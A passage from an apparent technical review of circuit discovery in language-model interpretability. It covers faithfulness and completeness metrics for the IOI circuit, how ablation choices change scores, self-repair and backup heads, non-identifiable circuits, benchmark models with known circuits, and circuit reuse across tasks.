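The circuit and the full model should still perform similarly after any set K of the circuit's components is removed from both. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, but if K is that whole circuit, removing K leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still works. Smaller choices of K can show that the model has a backup for just one part of the circuit.

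Minimality requires every part to be needed. For each part v, there should be some set K of other parts for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. Removing K first gives backups a chance to show an effect. A head that takes over only when another head fails would otherwise look useless.

### Why faithfulness can exceed 1

As with MIB's CPR measure, faithfulness rises above 1 when a circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. A faithfulness score below 0 means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. Since a score of 1.2 is no better than 0.8, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use |1 − faithfulness|, which they call unfaithfulness.

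A score close to 1 can also result from two omissions that cancel out. If a circuit lacks helpful heads that would add 1 to the logit difference and harmful heads that would subtract 1, it matches the model exactly. In a task where GPT-2 small names the category of a word, as in "diamonds, and other gems", one version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit, but circuits based on exact patching scores were far less faithful. Hanna and colleagues warned that this version of EAP-IG might have missed important heads that lower the model's performance.

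### The IOI circuit's scores

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit on all three criteria. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Wang and colleagues couldn't test completeness fully, because 26 heads form about 67 million sets. They tried ten random sets, each class of heads (such as all the name movers), and ten sets from a greedy search for the worst case. Incompleteness was small for the random sets and the classes, but the greedy search found sets where it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

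In the minimality test, each head in the circuit had a set K of other circuit heads such that, with K already removed, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's. For some heads, the change was little more than 1%.

A simpler circuit with only 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup name movers and some of the induction and duplicate-token heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour a circuit that lacks half of the known heads. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly bad cases for both circuits.

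### How the score depends on the test

The 87% figure comes from one experiment. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in the size of the units, whether they ablated nodes, edges or paths, the replacement value, the token positions, whether they destroyed or restored the clean signal, and whether they intervened on the circuit or on the rest of the model.

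Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit while varying details of the original method, which mean-ablated nodes at specific token positions.

| Change | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Calculate the mean activations from more prompts | Higher |
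| Use only sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at specific positions. When Miller and colleagues also ablated edges at specific positions, the median score was well over 100%.

The last row of the table concerns only how the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the model's average of 2.25 gives a recovery of 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

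The changes could affect other circuits even more. One circuit in Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With resample ablation, the circuit never gave the right answer, although random guessing would be right a third of the time. It did worse than chance because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the ablated parts supply evidence for a wrong answer. Mean ablation gave a very different result. Miller and colleagues note that the researchers who found this circuit were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

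Ablating nodes sometimes gives a higher score than ablating edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to find circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. They tested each circuit once with only its selected edges intact, and once with every outgoing edge intact for any component that sends information along a selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test because it keeps many connections that the algorithm had removed. Scores from the two kinds of test therefore can't be converted with a fixed correction.

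If one paper reports 87% and another reports 80%, we can't conclude that the first found the better circuit unless both used the same test. Researchers may also find a different circuit if they use a different test. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues might have included different edges if they had seen scores above 100% or below 0%.

### Overlap with a known circuit

The older test, overlap with a known circuit, avoids this problem, but a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail to reproduce the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the nodes in the known IOI circuit and found that it was 0% faithful. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task was 51% faithful.

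One missing edge can be enough to cause this. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful. This is probably because EAP's circuit lacked the edge to the first MLP layer, which counts as only one edge in a measure of overlap.

Hanna and colleagues also ran circuits on each other's tasks. Across pairs of tasks, node overlap correlated with faithfulness at 0.86, but most of this correlation came from pairs with very high or very low overlap. The circuits for naming a word's category and a capital's country had a moderate overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58% of all the nodes in the two circuits were in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so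 it can't predict this difference.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the three criteria into strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as the model is to outperform the circuit.
- **Independence:** After the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
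- **Minimality:** Removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing most edges from randomly added paths, which presumably do nothing.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were in the compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues had used to test ACDC, and researchers had found the other four in trained models. One of those four, the docstring circuit, completes variable names in Python documentation.

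| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the four circuits from trained models passed all three tests. The two that passed any test came from small models without MLP layers. The docstring circuit passed only one, and that result is doubtful because the paper's appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges had a significant effect.

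The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit scoring 1% below the model on every prompt would fail, because it would never outperform the model. The IOI circuit outperformed the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three on 3% to 10%. However, a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data show no significant departure from the ideal, so passing is easier with a small sample. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure.

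The minimality result for IOI can be consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head mattered, because a head can matter even if some of its edges don't. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads and could remove other heads first, while Shi and colleagues tested single edges with the rest of the circuit in place. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

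The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. For all four tasks, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside it. The published circuits therefore contain parts that are important to their tasks, even though they don't meet the ideal definition.

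### New prompts for the same task

Researchers usually find and test a circuit on prompts from the same few templates. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts with one or two extra sentences that repeat the right answer, similar to those Wang and colleagues had used to confuse the full model. If the circuit discards every repeated name, it should fail on these prompts.

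| Mentions of the right name | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The repetition made the full model perform worse but hardly affected the circuit. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information only from the second "John", and the test ablates their inputs from every other token. They can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so the later heads always steer attention away from "John". The full model has no such restriction, so in this case a score above 1 came from the test and not from missing negative heads.

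When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, they found all the same heads. The new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their edges with the original, and the added edges came from the extra tokens. The heads therefore generalised to the new prompts, but the original list of edges did not.

A broader test gave less encouraging results. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter of the prompts. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, then ran it on related variants. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Some prompts listed objects in boxes and asked what one box contained. In Qwen 2.5, a circuit found on questions about the first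 object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Some changes in wording affect a circuit more than others. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction in a rating prompt changed the circuit only about as much as drawing a new sample of data did. But for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be infeasible, since people can phrase the task in countless ways. That conclusion depends on the assumption that different edges reflect different computations, which Bayat Makou and colleagues dispute.

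### What an average conceals

Researchers usually report faithfulness as an average over many prompts. If the full model scores 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 6 and 0, the average faithfulness is 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found large variation between prompts for the IOI circuit. Even the middle half of the faithfulness scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

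Wu and colleagues argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's change in behaviour between the clean and corrupted prompts divided by the model's change, which is close to zero on some prompts. If the model's logit difference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.5, the score is 5,000%, although the two changes differ by only 0.49. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits that explain the answer to a single prompt, also found the normalised score unreliable on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and proposed a different measure. Small denominators can explain the extreme scores, but they explain the spread among ordinary prompts less convincingly.

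One remedy is to compare the circuit's predictions with the full model's prompt by prompt. Haklay and colleagues report how often the two predict the same token, alongside the usual ratio. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel out in this measure, but it doesn't detect changes too small to alter the predicted token.

A mixture of mechanisms can also be hard to see in an average. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 using a dataset of half addition problems and half questions about boxes.

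| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the specialised circuits. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of them, so it had combined two mechanisms. If a dataset meant to cover one task contained a similar mixture, we could not detect it from the faithfulness score.

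### Can a score still be informative?

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, but they don't conclude that faithfulness scores are meaningless. For example, one of the compiled transformers outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same on every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy.

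ACDC had done poorly on these models when it used corrupted prompts because the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resample ablation as the reference, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to IOI. Zero ablation tests for everything the model needs, including whatever tells it that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that information, so it tests only how the model chooses between the names. The 87% measures how well the circuit reproduces that choice. Scores for the same task and ablation are also comparable, which allows MIB to rank methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports faithfulness under several ablation methods, which shows researchers whether a result depends on one of them.

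This defence works best for the choice of replacement value, where each option corresponds to a different question about the model. It doesn't cover the order of averaging or the number of prompts behind a mean activation, which can change the score without changing the question. Miller and colleagues think the choice between ablating nodes and edges has a right answer, because researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges at certain positions should test it that way. The 87% for the IOI circuit comes from ablating nodes, so it is not the score of the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

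## Can different circuits explain the same behaviour?

More than one circuit can be faithful to the same behaviour. One reason is redundancy, where the model has backup components that take over when the usual ones fail. The other is non-identifiability, where the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Redundancy doesn't rule out a single full account of the model, because a sufficiently complete circuit could include all the backups. Non-identifiability is a harder problem because the explanations that pass the tests may contradict one another.

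### Backup heads

The best-known case of redundancy is in the IOI circuit, where disabling the three name mover heads lowers the logit difference by only 5%. GPT-2 small without these heads is therefore a highly faithful subgraph, even though they normally supply the answer.

Wang and colleagues identified the eight backup name movers by disabling the name movers and picking the heads that then had the largest direct effects on the logits. In normal runs, four of these heads resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one mainly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

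The two negative name movers also help compensate for the loss of the name movers, because they then attend less to the right name and so lower its logit less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to these two heads.

### Self-repair in other models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation, now usually called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one attention layer at a time. They expected each ablation to lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because later layers would also lose that layer's output. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect.

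Two changes in later layers explained the difference. Another attention layer contributed more to the answer, and MLP layers that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect of layer 23 (of 32) explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, and almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers.

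Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They define it as

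self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. After resample ablation it adds roughly nothing, so its direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who measured only the fall in the logit would miss more than half of the head's normal contribution.

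Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's original effect. When self-repair exceeded the original effect, the model did better without the head.

### What causes self-repair?

Some self-repair comes from normalisation and doesn't involve any other head or MLP layer. Removing a useful head usually shrinks the residual stream, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest. The scaling factor of the final normalisation then falls from S to S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

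change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head raises S/S′ to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.29 of the 0.5 lost.

Rushing and Nanda could isolate this effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation comes after the heads. On the tokens where one head's direct effect was largest, resample ablation of that head lowered the scaling factor in 91% of cases, mean ablation in 99% and zero ablation in all of them. Zero ablation of another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping. Across models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this figure as only a rough guide.

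Individual neurons can also cause self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes the neuron's response too, so the logit falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. The neurons responsible seem to vary between prompts, so a researcher can't simply add a fixed set of them to the circuit.

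Rushing and Nanda also propose a more speculative explanation, in which many components successively improve the model's prediction of the next token. An early head might respond to a signal that a name is needed, then write a signal that the need has been met. Ablating that head leaves the first signal in the residual stream, where a later head can respond to it. Backup name movers start copying names when they receive the name movers' input, which supports this idea. However, previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to have such backups, so the explanation probably doesn't apply to every head.

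### What this means for ablation

McGrath and colleagues point out that self-repair is a problem for automated methods that rank components by the effect of ablating them, because a head with good backups can look unimportant.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery, which only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even greatly underestimating their importance may not change that decision. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified because self-repair differs between them. To reduce the problem, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the scaling factor fixed, or patching single paths instead of whole components.

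### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation. They used MLPs without attention that were small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran every possible subgraph as if it were the whole network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to describe every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A neuron can fit several descriptions. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR, but with a cutoff of 1.5 it computes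 AND. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. To test whether a group of neurons represents a step, the researchers swapped the group's activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

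As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts leave out networks with no valid explanation. The researchers also skipped the densest circuits to save time, so the true numbers of interpretations are higher.

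Some of the 85 XOR circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing, which a minimality test would remove. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations still left more than one.

It is harder to tell whether language models have the same problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, but only up to about four. This suggests that a model with many tasks might allow fewer explanations for each one. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so more neurons and more realistic data didn't remove the problem. They argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in large models should have to show why.

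### How much do discovered circuits vary?

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can run a discovery method repeatedly and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

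| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Prompts where circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling probably had the largest effect because a resampled dataset repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the originals, so it contains less information. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts. The circuits also varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

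Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, even the exact effect of patching an edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A small change in the data can therefore push an edge above or below the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues used bootstrapping to reduce this problem.

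Changing the method's settings affected the circuits more than changing the prompts did. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the two circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts.

The IOI results from the same model are weaker evidence that different circuits can explain the same behaviour. Two methods found circuits that shared only one edge (an overlap of 0.071), but both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so neither is a good explanation of the behaviour.

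Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable results don't prove non-identifiability, since more data or better estimates might remove some of the variation. Their measure also gives every edge the same weight, so a circuit could have a stable core of important edges alongside many minor ones that vary. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They also suggest that researchers could report a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single circuit.

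### Models with known circuits

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is still no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers therefore build models with circuits they have chosen in advance, so that they can check whether a discovery method finds the true circuit.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations roughly match a transformer's components. An operation that acts on each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. The compiler works in six steps:

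1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It works out which values each operation can produce.
3. It translates each operation into a head or an MLP layer.
4. It assigns these components to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, so that no two variables overlap.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

One example is the compiled transformer that computes the proportion of x's so far at each position. For the input "x a c x", an MLP layer marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to and including each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The other attention layer and MLP layer do nothing.

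Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights, no superposition and none of the usual normalisation. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic models for *InterpBench* by training new transformers to follow the compiled circuits. Of the 86 models, 85 are based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

Gupta and colleagues started with an existing method that assigns each part of the compiled circuit to a head or MLP layer in the new transformer. During training, the method swaps in activations from another input at matching parts of both models, and penalises the new model if the two models' outputs differ. Components outside the circuit could still affect the output, so they added a second penalty, which applies whenever swapping an outside component's activations changes the answer. They trained the models until every validation example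 passed both kinds of test.

The resulting models' weights look much more like those of ordinary transformers, but their circuits still depend somewhat on the ablation method. Some components outside the circuit had an effect under zero ablation, though none did under mean ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may therefore not be entirely correct.

### Do discovery methods find the known circuit?

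Miller and colleagues showed that ACDC can recover compiled circuits perfectly, but InterpBench is a harder test. ACDC and EAP-IG performed best on its 16 main models, with no statistically significant difference between them, while plain EAP did poorly. ACDC also did significantly better than Subnetwork Probing, although earlier comparisons based on circuits found by hand had shown no clear winner.

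EAP may have performed poorly partly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the models passed every test. EAP relies on the gradient at a single point, so small gradients would put it at a disadvantage that it might not have in an ordinary model.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a minimum test, since a method that can't find circuits in such simple models is unlikely to find them in large ones. A good result is less informative because each model performs only one task, and the IOI model has just 24 heads. The training also removes redundancy by penalising any component outside the circuit that affects the answer. Success on these models can't show that a method would cope with backup heads, or that an ordinary model has only one valid circuit.

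### Does an explanation have to be unique?

On one view described by Méloux and colleagues, two contradictory explanations leave us without an understanding of how the network works. Explanations can coexist if they answer different questions or describe different levels of detail, but the explanations of the XOR network answered the same question at the same level. If uniqueness matters, researchers need stricter tests. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because having one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for leaving anything out.

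The other view is that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control what the model does. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Defenders of a method for locating an algorithm's variables in a network's activations made a similar argument after critics warned that its interventions might work by activating normally dormant pathways, which would misrepresent the model's usual mechanism. The defenders replied that the method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model.

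Whether an explanation is good enough in this practical sense depends on its purpose. An account of the IOI circuit without the backup heads is enough to predict that repeating the right name will make GPT-2 small more likely to give the wrong one. But it isn't enough for someone who wants to stop the model from giving the right name, because removing the three name movers hardly changes the logit difference. That person would need to know about the backup heads, but wouldn't need to show that their explanation was the only possible one.

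## Do different tasks use different parts of the model?

A circuit that produces one behaviour may contribute to many others, so anyone who edits or removes it needs to know what else will change. This would be easier to predict in a modular model, where the same parts matter across examples of a task, unrelated tasks rely on different parts, and removing one task's parts does little harm to other tasks. A circuit may meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, a component that every task relies on would matter consistently across examples of each task, but removing it would harm them all.

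### Related tasks share attention heads

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used GPT-2 medium to compare IOI with a task about coloured objects. The prompt for that task describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. Wang and colleagues had doubted that the IOI circuit carries over to GPT-2 medium, but Merullo and colleagues found all its main classes of head there, with minor differences.

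"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" reports 29 important heads in GPT-2 medium for indirect object identification (IOI) and 28 for coloured objects. The two sets share 25 heads, or 78% of the 32 heads that appear in either set. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share only about two. On both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word (the name "John" or the object "pencil"), and name movers copy the answer. The main difference is in how other heads affect where the name movers attend. On IOI, three S-inhibition heads make them attend less to the repeated name, while on coloured objects, three other heads make them attend more to the right colour.

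The S-inhibition heads were also active on coloured objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours, and the model chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and a negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. The name movers then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the IOI account predicts, so the connection between S-inhibition heads and name movers seems to work the same way on both tasks. The intervention isn't a practical way to improve the model, because it requires knowing the answer in advance.

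Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found that the circuits GPT-2 small uses to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months also share components. Removing any one of four heads lowered performance by 28% to 79% on all three tasks. One of these heads detects items that are in sequence, another passes this information to the last position, and a third attends to the latest item. An MLP layer then seems to perform most of the computation that finds the next item.

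They found heads with similar roles in Llama 2 7B and tested whether arithmetic also depends on them. With the heads for any one of the three sequence tasks ablated, the model failed on 98% to 100% of two-digit additions and 92% to 96% of subtractions. With random sets of heads ablated, it failed on 33% of additions and 20% of subtractions. However, all their test prompts involved numbers or sequences, so we can't tell whether the model also needs these heads for unrelated tasks.

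Not all circuits overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a class of heads that often differ between unrelated tasks, while two ways of prompting for the same task share 73% of them on average. These comparisons cover only heads. Merullo and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their circuits, as Wang and colleagues had done, so we can't tell from the 78% whether the two tasks share MLP layers.

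### Combining circuits

If circuits are reusable modules, we should be able to combine them to perform new tasks. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this on a small transformer trained only to edit sequences of symbols. For example, the "repeat" operation turns "A B C" into "A B C A B C", "reverse" turns it into "C B A", and "echo" turns it into "A B C C". For each of ten operations, they trained gates to find a circuit made up of single numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP layers.

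Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo, but a circuit containing the units of both reached 78% accuracy. A combined circuit keeps more of the model than either original, which may account for some of the gain. Combining the circuits for reverse and "swap", which exchanges the first and last symbols, gave only 33% accuracy on "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end. This combined circuit also scored 45% on reverse, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone. Independent modules shouldn't interfere with each other this much.

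The circuits for repeat, echo and swap could all copy a sequence unchanged, but the copy circuit couldn't perform their operations. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) found a similar one-way relationship in models that predict missing amino acids in proteins. The circuit for completing approximate repeats also worked on exact repeats, but the circuits for exact repeats didn't fully work on approximate ones. In both studies, the circuit for the harder task seems to include what the easier task needs.

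### A test with unrelated tasks

Two tasks may share a component because they use the same algorithm or because every task needs it. To distinguish these cases, Li and Subramani compared six tasks, several of them unrelated: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They used Qwen3 4B and two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each model and task, they took these steps:

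1. They scored every head and MLP layer on 1,000 examples, using either EAP-IG or RelP. The highest-scoring 10% on an example form that example's circuit.
2. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits.
3. They set the outputs of these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of all six tasks.

They then repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons as the units. They measured consistency as "reuse", the share of each example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over the examples. If the examples' circuits were random, almost no unit would appear in half of them, so reuse would be close to zero.

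To measure specificity, they compared the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the other five:

specificity gap = accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is ablated − average accuracy lost when another task's circuit is ablated

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. The table also shows how much more damage ablating a task's own circuit did than ablating a random control set.

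| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse within a task | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Extra damage compared with a random set, as a share of original accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it. Ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy on the task about as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but inconsistent across examples, since most of the neurons that mattered on one example weren't in the task's circuit.

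The random sets were supposed to contain as many heads and MLP layers as the circuit, all from outside it. That is impossible for the EAP-IG component circuits, because each contains more than half of its model's MLP layers, and the addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains all 28. The 56% in the table is therefore hard to interpret. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem, because it compares circuits with each other. But two circuits that each contain most of the MLP layers must overlap, which makes a large gap less likely.

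### What the tasks share

In the original version of Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers, although MLP layers make up only about 4% of the model's components. The other three were attention heads, and none of them has a role particular to one task. Li and Subramani didn't analyse what the MLP layers do, but they looked at the heads' attention patterns. One head mostly attends to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which often means that a head is doing little. Another attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in addition or the names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the beginning of the text and the prompt, including the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

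They also split each pair of circuits into shared components and components used by only one of the two tasks. For this test, they counted only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating a task's unshared components usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself.

Addition was the clear exception. Ablating the components found in its circuit but not in the other task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of components, addition was also the task whose circuit was specific in most models. A head or MLP layer can therefore be fairly specific to a task, but this was unusual among these six tasks.

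### Neurons and learned features

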